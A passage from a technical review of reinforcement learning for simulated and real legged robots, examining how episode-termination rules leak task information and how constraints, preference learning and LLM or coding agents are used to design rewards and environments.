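| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, which counts only if the red one is already open | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |

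A constant positive reward failed every time in all five tasks.

In Empty, the agent can end the episode only by succeeding, so a negative reward is enough to specify the task. In RedBlueDoors, the fastest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately, which is a failure. GoToDoor is in between, because an agent that heads for the nearest door will sometimes find the red one. Jena and colleagues report a GoToDoor success rate of 25% in their text, the expected rate with four doors, but 38% in their table.

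DoorKey is difficult for another reason. The agent has to find a key and unlock a door before it gets any sign of progress. Episodes end only in success, so a constant negative reward makes the right behaviour optimal, but the termination rule doesn't make that behaviour easy to find.

Kostrikov and colleagues implement their remedy, the learned absorbing-state reward, by adding an input that marks the absorbing state and letting the discriminator classify that state like any other. If the expert's demonstrations end at a goal, the discriminator treats entering the absorbing state as expert behaviour and rewards it. They tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward formula, the arm failed completely without the remedy, even with 600 human demonstrations, but quickly learned to imitate them when the remedy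 was added.

The remedy works less well when an episode can end in several ways, because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. In GoToDoor, the agent reaches that state whichever door it opens. At γ = 0.99, the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times as much as the same reward on a single step, so it can outweigh the extra reward the discriminator gives for opening the red door. The method's success rate on GoToDoor is 26%, which is close to chance. Jena and colleagues tested their own version, built on PPO, so the original might do better.

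They recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. It matched or beat the other methods in all five tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that this formula can make agents end episodes early. The grid-world results don't settle the question for walking robots, for which ending an episode early means failing.

### Replacing the fall rule with a learned penalty

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and a standard algorithm trained the agent on that reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, including Hopper, Walker and Ant.

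"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that termination conditions contained information about the task even when the agent could not observe the reward. The experiments therefore removed all variable-length episodes so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance. In the robotics tasks, a penalty for leaving the permitted range replaced each rule that ended the episode when the robot fell, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from comparisons of its behavior. The Atari games still reset after the last life, but the agent received no signal that this had happened, and the on-screen score was covered.

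The preference for an upright posture moved into the instructions given to the raters. For Hopper, raters chose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and broke ties by the height of its centre. For Ant, they looked first at whether the robot was standing upright and used speed only to break ties. Human feedback on Ant worked much better than comparisons generated from the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright.

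Removing the fall rule also allowed new behaviours. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do repeated backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Gym's usual tilt limit of 0.2 radians would have ended the episode after about 11 degrees of rotation, so no learned reward could have produced a complete flip.

The paper doesn't report results with the original terminations left in, so it gives a reason for caution but doesn't measure the leak. It does show that reward-learning researchers treated the fall rule as a source of supervision at a time when many locomotion papers listed it as a setup detail.

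### Curiosity without an end-of-episode signal

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with no task reward. Each agent had a model that predicted the result of its next action, and the agent earned more reward when the prediction was worse. They tested this method in 54 environments, mostly Atari games.

The reward was a squared error, so it could never be negative. With ordinary termination, it would have acted partly as a survival bonus, even in places the agent already knew well. Burda and colleagues illustrate the problem with Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A reward of +1 for each step the agent survives is enough for a high score, because the agent has to keep hitting the ball to stay alive.

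They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and let the learner bootstrap across each death. Dying became an ordinary transition to the start of the game, with no built-in loss of future reward. The agents still avoided dying because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there earned them little reward. The resets still favoured survival, but now because of where they sent the agent. If each game had started somewhere unfamiliar, a curious agent might have been rewarded for dying.

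The Ant agent learned a walking-like movement from curiosity alone, which suggests that some locomotion can emerge without a speed reward or a fall signal. The evidence is a video. Distance along the track would have been an unfair measure because a curious agent may move in any direction.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a later experiment that hid the termination signal but kept the ordinary reward. In Catch, a game in which a paddle has to catch a ball, the A2C algorithm's normalised score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007 when the game still reset but the learner received no signal. An artificial signal every 29 steps restored the score to 0.992.

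A termination signal on a fixed schedule can't indicate whether the paddle caught the ball, so A2C probably needed it to separate the results of one attempt from those of the next. Hiding the signal barely changed the reward rate of another algorithm, Disco, in a small version of Breakout. A drop in performance after removing the signal therefore doesn't by itself show that the signal revealed the goal. The constant-reward tests avoid this ambiguity because the reward contains no information about the goal.

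### Learning only the sign of the reward

The documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, uses these findings to warn generally about *variable-horizon environments*, where an episode's length depends on what the agent does. Designers write the termination condition for each task by hand, so it contains a lot of information about the intended reward.

The documentation's examples are two standard small tasks, CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, a car must climb a hill and the episode ends when it reaches the top. A reward-learning algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward, because a constant positive reward makes it optimal to keep the pole up and a constant negative reward makes it optimal to reach the hilltop quickly. An algorithm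 biased towards positive rewards will therefore look good on CartPole and bad on MountainCar, regardless of how well it can infer a reward. The paired tests in *DERAIL* can detect this bias.

The documentation argues that correcting the bias with absorbing states only lets every algorithm exploit the termination condition equally well. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but a high score is still weak evidence of how an algorithm would do in a task without such a helpful termination condition.

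The library therefore raises an error when a user tries to train any of three reward-learning methods, two based on adversarial imitation and one on human preferences, in a variable-horizon environment. Users can override the error. The check doesn't apply to methods that copy individual actions, because they don't use episode length. A companion project, seals, provides fixed-horizon versions of many common MuJoCo tasks.

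According to the documentation, an override is acceptable for studying the bias itself or checking that software runs. It is also acceptable when the termination condition is trivial and the target behaviour is complex, such as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. The fall rule helps, but the robot still has to learn nearly all of the task. Even then, researchers are asked to disclose the leak prominently.

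It is less clear whether this exception should cover walking. The fall rule is as simple as the rule in the Rubik's cube example, but staying upright is a large part of walking. A fixed horizon also has a drawback, since variable horizons tend to speed up training, according to the documentation.

### What comparisons between clips cannot reveal

Learning from human comparisons makes the sign of the reward especially hard to recover. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring one clip to another depends on the difference between their total rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$:

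$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If both clips in a comparison last three steps, adding a constant c to every reward adds 3c to both totals and leaves their difference unchanged, so the comparisons fit every value of c equally well. But when episode length can vary, c can determine whether the agent tries to end the episode or keep it going. Christiano and colleagues could shift their learned rewards to average zero because they had already removed variation in episode length.

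Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a partial solution. They include some clips in which the episode ends before the last step, and fix the reward after the ending at zero. If every step pays −1, a clip with three steps before any ending totals −3 and a clip that ends after two steps totals −2, so the model predicts a preference for the clip that ends early. If every step pays +1, the totals are 3 and 2 and the prediction reverses. A person's choice between the two clips is therefore evidence about whether the reward per step is positive or negative.

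Knox and colleagues tested this on human comparisons from a delivery game. The agent moves around a grid, gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for running into a sheep, and most moves also lose points. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. Without the early-ending clips, the usual model led to a policy that scored −12.7. With those clips included, the same model led to near-optimal policies even when they split the 1,812 comparisons into five training sets.

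They also tested another model, in which people choose between clips by how far the actions in each clip fall short of the best available ones. It scored 0.999 without any early-ending clips. Adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, so under this model the comparisons contain information about the constant. The missing information was therefore a limitation of the usual model rather than of human comparisons in general.

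Setting the reward to zero after an episode ends is itself an assumption. People might value an early finish because it frees the robot for other work, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their solution would misrepresent this preference. They also observe that researchers often impose a fixed horizon on tasks without explaining what this assumes about the best policy. With a fixed horizon, the learned reward for a walking robot must assign some value to lying on the floor, possibly with few comparisons from which to learn that value.

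The practice has continued. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, introduced a method that learns from comparisons and ranked demonstrations together, and tested it on four Gymnasium tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant. They required a finite horizon "to reduce complications" in the learning and modified some environments accordingly, but they don't mention the leak as a reason.

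### Two hoppers, with and without termination

When Voelcker and colleagues removed termination from the Gym hopper, only MBPO performed worse. Termination therefore explains little of the gap described earlier between the Gym and DeepMind Control hoppers for SAC and ALM, though it may explain more for MBPO.

On the Control Suite, a hopper that falls over gets no reward for the rest of the episode. Voelcker and colleagues say that this makes the reward effectively sparser, since an agent early in training spends most of its time on the ground with no signal that it is improving. The lack of termination may therefore do more harm under this reward than under Gym's, so a test that removes termination from Gym's hopper may underestimate the harm on the Control Suite.

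ALM and MBPO, which both learn a model of the environment and train partly on its predictions, fail on the Control Suite. Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, another algorithm of this kind, does well on the suite's hopper, so these failures don't show that such methods need termination.

Voelcker and colleagues also tried DIAYN, a method that learns a set of skills without any task reward. A discriminator predicts the current skill from the states the body visits, and the policy receives a higher reward when the skill is easier to identify. The original DIAYN experiments used Gym's hopper with early termination and produced a variety of moving skills. On the Control Suite's hopper, the body went straight into a distinct pose for each skill and stayed there. In nearly all the examples they show, it had stopped moving within 100 steps.

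Their explanation is that static poses are easy for the discriminator to tell apart. A hopper that can lie on the ground indefinitely has many such poses available. Under Gym's rule, any pose with the torso low or tilted ends the episode, so skills that last have to differ from one another while keeping the body upright. If this explanation is right, the termination rule was much of the reason the original skills looked like locomotion, although the method officially used no reward.

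The comparison doesn't isolate termination, however. DIAYN ignores the task reward, so the difference in rewards can't explain the result, but the differences in bodies, observations and actions could. Voelcker and colleagues also wrote their own version of DIAYN. Running it on Gym's hopper with and without termination would be a cleaner test, but they don't report one.

### How much of the task is survival?

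An agent can learn to survive from a constant reward, so the leak should be largest in tasks where most of the score comes from survival. The table gives a rough comparison based on the reward formulas above, ignoring effort penalties and assuming that the body stays up for the whole episode.

| Task | Reward per step when standing | Reward per step when moving | Standing as a share of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
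| Gym Hopper at 2 m/s | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Gym Humanoid at 4 m/s | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Heess and colleagues' humanoid at 4 m/s | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.5% |
| HalfCheetah at any forward speed | 0 | Depends on speed | 0% |

A humanoid that learned only to stand could therefore earn half as much as a fast runner in Gym, but almost nothing under the reward used by Heess and colleagues. HalfCheetah never terminates, so a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from.

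These percentages measure how well a learner could score without being rewarded for moving, not how much the fall rule shapes the gait once a speed reward is present. For the humanoid trained by Heess and colleagues, standing earns very little reward, yet the head-height rule still excludes crawling and sliding. A constant-reward test would detect almost no leak there, even if the rule strongly affected how the humanoid ran.

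The leak also depends on how specific the termination rule is. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce recorded movements, uses much more specific rules than Hopper's. For its rat, fruit fly and stick insect, an episode ends when the body's position, orientation or joint angles stray too far from the recording. The stated purpose is to make training more efficient by avoiding states from which the animal can't recover. But under such a rule, even a constant positive reward would favour following the recording within the permitted error.

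## Terminations used openly as specification, and automated environment design

Some robotics groups deliberately use termination as specification. They express preferences as limits instead of reward terms, and a robot that crosses a limit loses part of its future reward.

### From the size of a violation to a probability of termination

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", trained a small four-legged robot called Solo in this way. The designer writes each limit as a quantity $c_i$ that is positive only when the robot breaks it. For a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, $c_i$ is the torque minus 3. The probability of termination at each step is

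$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, or zero if the robot is within the limit. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violations in recent training data, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit.

Suppose a joint applies 3.6 newton-metres, which is 0.6 over its limit, the largest recent violation was 1.2, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. The violation is half the recent maximum, so δ is half of $p_i^{\max}$, or 0.125. The learner then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 0.875. If the expected return would otherwise be 100, the violation lowers it by 12.5. The simulator doesn't reset the robot, so it keeps moving.

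Reducing the torque to 3.3 newton-metres would halve the loss, so the learner receives a signal for improving while it is still over the limit. An ordinary fall rule treats every violation alike. The penalty also becomes stricter as training proceeds. Once the largest recent violation has dropped to 0.6, an excess of 0.6 incurs a loss of 25 instead of 12.5.

The formula uses only the largest term, so a robot that is badly breaking one limit loses nothing more by slightly breaking another. Like the survival theorem described earlier, it assumes that rewards are never negative.

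### Solo's limits and what they achieved

Chane-Sane and colleagues divided the limits into safety limits, which protect the robot, and style limits, which make it move naturally.

| Purpose | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Contact by the knees or trunk | None allowed |
| Safety | Force on each foot | 50 N |
| Safety | Torque at each joint | 3 N m |
| Safety | Joint velocity | 16 rad/s |
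| Safety | Joint acceleration | 800 rad/s² |
| Safety | Rate of change of the joint targets | 80 rad/s |
| Style | Tilt of the trunk | 0.1 rad |
| Style | Hip angle | 0.2 rad |
| Style | Time each foot spends in the air, when moving | 0.25 s |
| Style | Feet on the ground at once, when moving | 2 |
| Style | Pose when commanded to stand | The default pose |

The style limits apply only on flat ground. The maximum probability of termination is 1 throughout training for collisions and foot forces, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 for the other limits so that the policy can explore early on. Many of the limits apply separately to each joint or foot, so the full list has more than 60 entries.

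The only remaining reward was for following a commanded velocity. A second version also turned this into a limit, requiring the robot to stay within 0.2 metres per second or 0.2 radians per second of the command. With the whole task expressed as limits, a constant positive reward would in principle be enough.

In simulation on flat ground, the version with a velocity reward scored 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated method for learning under constraints scored 593 and exceeded it 8% of the time. Two stricter versions of the termination rule, one that stopped the reward at any violation and one that set the maximum termination probability to 1 for every limit, scored zero. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so strict rules give it no useful feedback. These rules may have described the desired behaviour accurately,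 but the robot could not learn it from them.

The real robot then attempted an obstacle course. Each success rate comes from 40 attempts, ten for each of four training runs.

| | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average success | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Velocity as a limit | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
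| Style limits on all terrain | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The last row gives direct evidence that a posture limit can interfere with climbing. The robot has to tilt its body to climb a platform roughly as high as itself, but the limit keeps its trunk within 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) of level. The same limit seems harmless on flat ground.

The first two rows show that rewards and terminations are only partly interchangeable. Solo learned the course whether its velocity target was set as a reward or as a termination limit, but the policies differed. With the reward, the robot often would not climb the stairs sideways. With the limit, it climbed them twice as often but exceeded the torque limit more. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the second policy was more likely to try unsafe movements. The formula offers one possible reason. A robot that stops in front of the stairs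 is already breaking the velocity limit, so exceeding the torque limit by a smaller relative amount adds nothing to its loss.

Designers can also add a behaviour by imposing a limit. When Chane-Sane and colleagues capped trunk height, the Solo robot learned to walk in a crouch.

### Counting the designer's numbers

In the version with a velocity reward, the reward has a single purpose, but the designer still chose many numbers:

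- nine numerical limits from the table;
- two thresholds, for when the ground counts as flat and when the robot counts as moving;
- four settings for the termination probability, namely the maximum for strict limits, the starting and final maximums for the rest, and the rate at which the running average changes;
- six numbers for the action space, namely the stiffness and damping of the PD controller, the scale of the actions, and three default leg angles.

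That makes 21 numbers, not counting the constants inside the velocity reward, the terrain, the observations or the random disturbances. Chane-Sane and colleagues contrast their method with reward functions of about a dozen terms. Those rewards also need an action space, so the fairest comparison is between the first 15 numbers on this list and about a dozen weights plus any thresholds inside the terms. By that count, their method's specification is not clearly smaller.

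Some of the numbers are easier to choose than a reward weight, however. Solo's motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres, so the hardware determines the torque limit. That a foot should spend a quarter of a second in the air, or that the hips should stay within 0.2 radian, is a preference about gait, and someone has to try values and look at the results.

### A reward that doesn't mention walking

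Milosevic and colleagues, who proved that a survival bonus is the multiplier on a survival constraint, also trained simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles to walk, using the reward 1 − effort. This reward alone favours not walking, because a body that does nothing makes the least effort.

The instruction to walk comes from the limits. They cover the target velocity, the force of the feet on the ground (at most 1.3 times body weight), the torque at each joint and the use of muscles. The learner adds up the violations $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and computes the probability of continuing as

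$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda(c_1 + c_2 + \dots)}.$$

The strength λ rises from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps. At full strength, a total violation of 1 multiplies the current and later rewards by 0.82. Unlike Solo's rule, this one adds the violations together, so every one counts. Milosevic and colleagues left out a comparison without the limits because the best behaviour would then be a trivial alternative to walking. In this task, the limits do more than the reward to specify the gait.

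They compared their method with one by Schumacher and colleagues that keeps adjusting the weight on effort during training. They measured *gait match*, the percentage of the gait cycle in which the model moves within one standard deviation of recorded human walking. Neither method trains on this measure. The two methods' best scores were within two percentage points of each other on all three bodies. On the 90-muscle body, the scores were 62.9% and 64.6%, and the limit-based method reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the other method.

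That difference is weaker evidence of faster learning than it appears. Each figure is the step count at the highest of about 500 evaluations, averaged over three training runs, and when a curve is nearly flat, a small fluctuation can move its peak by tens of millions of steps. The training curves are more convincing because they show the limit-based method reaching stable walking within about 5 to 10 million steps on every body, while the reference method oscillated as its reward weights changed.

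Milosevic and colleagues say that their method is "not tuning-free". They calibrated the thresholds for each body before training. The strength λ seems to need less careful tuning. In a simpler test on the 22-muscle body, with only the velocity limit, fixed λ values from 0.05 to 1.0 mainly affected early training.

### Where survival is the wrong measure

A survival probability suits limits that a body should respect at every moment. It is less suited to a *budget*, such as a limit on total fuel use or total exposure to a hazard, because a budget limits the average of the total $G$, whereas the survival probability is the average of $e^{-\lambda G}$.

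With λ = 0.2, the survival probability is 0.37 if every run accumulates a total violation of 5. It is also 0.37 if 37% of runs have no violations and the other 63% each accumulate 1,000, but the average total is then about 630. Once survival is close to zero, further violations hardly change it, so training does little to discourage them.

Milosevic and colleagues tested this weakness on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that sets a budget for accumulated cost. Their two algorithms greatly reduced violations compared with unconstrained learning, but didn't always meet the budget. On CarButton, one algorithm either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on λ. On PointGoal, neither met the budget of 25 after a million steps. After three million, one algorithm reached an average cost of 23.3 with a standard deviation of 11.4, so some runs probably still exceeded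 25.

### Are limits easier to choose than weights?

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, argue that they are. They trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one biped with three reward terms, for following a velocity command, using little torque and changing actions smoothly. Ten further preferences became constraints. Six of these cap how often something undesirable happens:

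- a joint's position, velocity or torque leaves its range (three constraints);
- a part other than the feet makes contact;
- the body gets too low or tilts too far;
- the feet touch the ground out of time with a chosen gait.

The other four concern unwanted body motion, slipping feet, foot clearance and excessive foot height.

Their algorithm doesn't use termination. It adds the logarithm of the room left under each limit to the objective. This term drops steeply as the policy approaches the limit. An untrained policy breaks many limits at once, as Solo did, so the algorithm first loosens each limit to slightly above the policy's current level and tightens it as the policy improves.

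The main argument for limits is that engineers can set them in physical units. An engineer who wants the feet to clear the ground by 10 centimetres can set the limit to 0.1 metre. With a reward term, the engineer would have to try different weights until the feet rose far enough, and might have to retune the weight after changing another term. Engineers can also read some limits directly from the file that describes the robot's joints and motors.

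Kim and colleagues report that they needed to tune only one reward coefficient when they changed robots. They scaled the torque weight inversely with the robot's mass, so a robot twice as heavy started with half the torque weight, and then adjusted a single multiplier after watching the robot move.

This claim covers only reward coefficients, not the permitted body height and tilt, the foot clearance or the gait timing. The first robot's torque weight also took trial and error. The gait constraint prescribes when each foot should be on the ground, and the policy observes a matching clock, so a trot in these experiments is largely the engineer's choice. The results support the narrower conclusion that fewer weights need retuning for a new robot. They don't establish how much time the constraints saved, although Kim and colleagues say that tuning rewards often takes several months.

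Park and colleagues cite the study as showing that constraints need less tuning than rewards to transfer across robots, but their citation adds no new evidence. When Chane-Sane and colleagues built their comparison method partly from Kim and colleagues' techniques, however, it had difficulty converging until they moved the preferences about air time and foot contacts from the constraints back into the reward. How much work a constraint saves therefore depends on the algorithm used to satisfy it.

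### Language models that write the reward

A program can also do some of the work. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each one, gives the model the results and the best code so far, and asks for improved versions. It doesn't change the observations, actions, starting states or termination rules that human engineers set. The generated rewards matched or beat human-written ones on all the Isaac tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks with robot hands.

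Park and colleagues tested whether the method could also design the rest of the environment. They had GPT-4 write different parts of the ANYmal task over five rounds, with 16 candidates per round. The score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely the robot follows its commands.

| Parts written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| None (human design) | 0.973 |
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
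| Observations | 0.967 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

GPT-4 designed any single component about as well as the engineers did, provided they had designed the rest. It did worse when it designed two components together, which fits the local optima that Park and colleagues had found among human-made components. Luck may account for part of the difference, because the paper gives only one score per combination, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average generated reward fails and that finding a good one takes several runs.

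These results date from 2024, and later systems have designed pairs more successfully. Jaswal and colleagues' joint search over rewards and observations solved a maze-like task that searching over rewards alone could not. They also applied it to a four-legged Go1 robot, which had to survive repeated shoves for 500 steps and stay within 10 centimetres of its starting point on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 30 designs in sequence, with training results as feedback. When retrained with ten seeds, the best design succeeded 48% of the time. Thirty designs written without feedback averaged 21.5%.

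An early design rewarded the robot for staying near the origin only if it was upright, so a robot that couldn't yet balance learned nothing about position. A revision based on the feedback dropped that condition, among other changes, and success in the search rose from 32% to 55%.

Each automated search took six to seven hours of computing and cost only $3 to $11 in language-model fees. The resulting design is complex, with 14 reward terms, including a survival bonus and a fall penalty, and a policy that takes 98 numbers as input. People still chose the action space, the measure of success and the rule that ends an episode when the robot tilts by more than about 73 degrees.

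Wolgast and Nieße searched for environment designs without a language model. They described each design with 15 variables covering the training data, observations, reward, episodes and actions. On five power-grid operation problems, an optimiser found designs that beat a manual one. A person first had to list the variables and their ranges. The learning algorithm stayed fixed during the search, and they warn that the resulting environment may suit only that algorithm.

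### Agents that write the whole environment

Coding agents can now edit files, start training runs and read the results. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, changing the reward and the terrain while a person gave high-level directions. In the best run, 97% of episodes lasted until the time limit. The agent took four of its reward terms from published implementations.

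Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, asked agents to build entire environments from a written task description and a file describing the robot. Their own system, ARPG, uses GPT-5.2 to decide, in a fixed order, the objective, the variables, the constraints, and the full set of states, actions and rewards, with checks along the way. They compared it with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each cell gives the number of environments out of ten that ran without errors, then the number that produced a successful policy.

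| Task | ARPG | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 |
| Ant | 9, 9 | 8, 4 | 9, 0 |
| Humanoid | 7, 4 | 5, 1 | 9, 0 |
| Reach with an arm | 9, 9 | 3, 2 | 10, 3 |
| Lift an object | 9, 4 | 6, 0 | 9, 0 |

Claude Code wrote code that ran for the humanoid in nine of ten attempts, but the humanoid never learned to walk. ARPG also failed every time on reaching and lifting when it generated its components in parallel instead of in order, although nearly all its code still ran. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that the parts of an environment depend on one another. ARPG's nine successes on Ant also show that a language model can now design all the parts together, at least for a familiar body.

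Je-Gal and colleagues inspected some of the failed environments and found termination rules that clashed with rewards. One Codex humanoid lost reward when its height dropped below 1.10 metres or when any part except the feet touched something with a force above 1 newton. The episode ended if its height dropped below 0.85 metres or the contact force exceeded 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object. A stumble it might have recovered from could therefore count as a failure.

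The clash is a plausible cause of the failures, but Je-Gal and colleagues don't report retraining with a corrected rule. Seo and colleagues trained humanoids successfully with a rule that ended episodes when anything but the feet touched the ground, so a strict contact rule doesn't by itself prevent successful training. The other faults may have mattered more. For example, several Claude Code designs multiplied the reward for forward speed by measures of uprightness and heading, so a policy earns little reward for moving until it learns to stay upright and on course.

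More capable models have come out since these tests, so current agents would probably fail less often. But the models may have seen Isaac Lab's public examples of locomotion and lifting tasks in training, so an unfamiliar robot could be harder.

For real robots, the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboCoach, an agent that revises training code. Its policies averaged 68% success on four transfer tasks, against 51% for reference policies prepared with matched budgets. Another survey, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), describes ENPIRE, a system that first builds procedures for resetting the robot, checking success and keeping it safe, with feedback from people. Coding agents start to change the policy and training code only after these procedures are built, and the human effort goes into the reset and the test of success.

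An automated designer also needs a definition of good movement. Je-Gal and colleagues illustrate their system, ARPG, with the request to "make the humanoid walk forward without falling". ARPG expanded this into an upright posture, a steady heading, little sideways drift and a minimum body height. Their main tests used more detailed descriptions. When they removed the explicit objectives and constraints from the humanoid description, an earlier version of ARPG still produced a sound design in eight of ten attempts. Codex succeeded in seven, up from one with the detailed description. These trials assessed only the designs, not trained policies, but they suggest that a language model can supply many of the usual preferences about posture without anyone writing them down.
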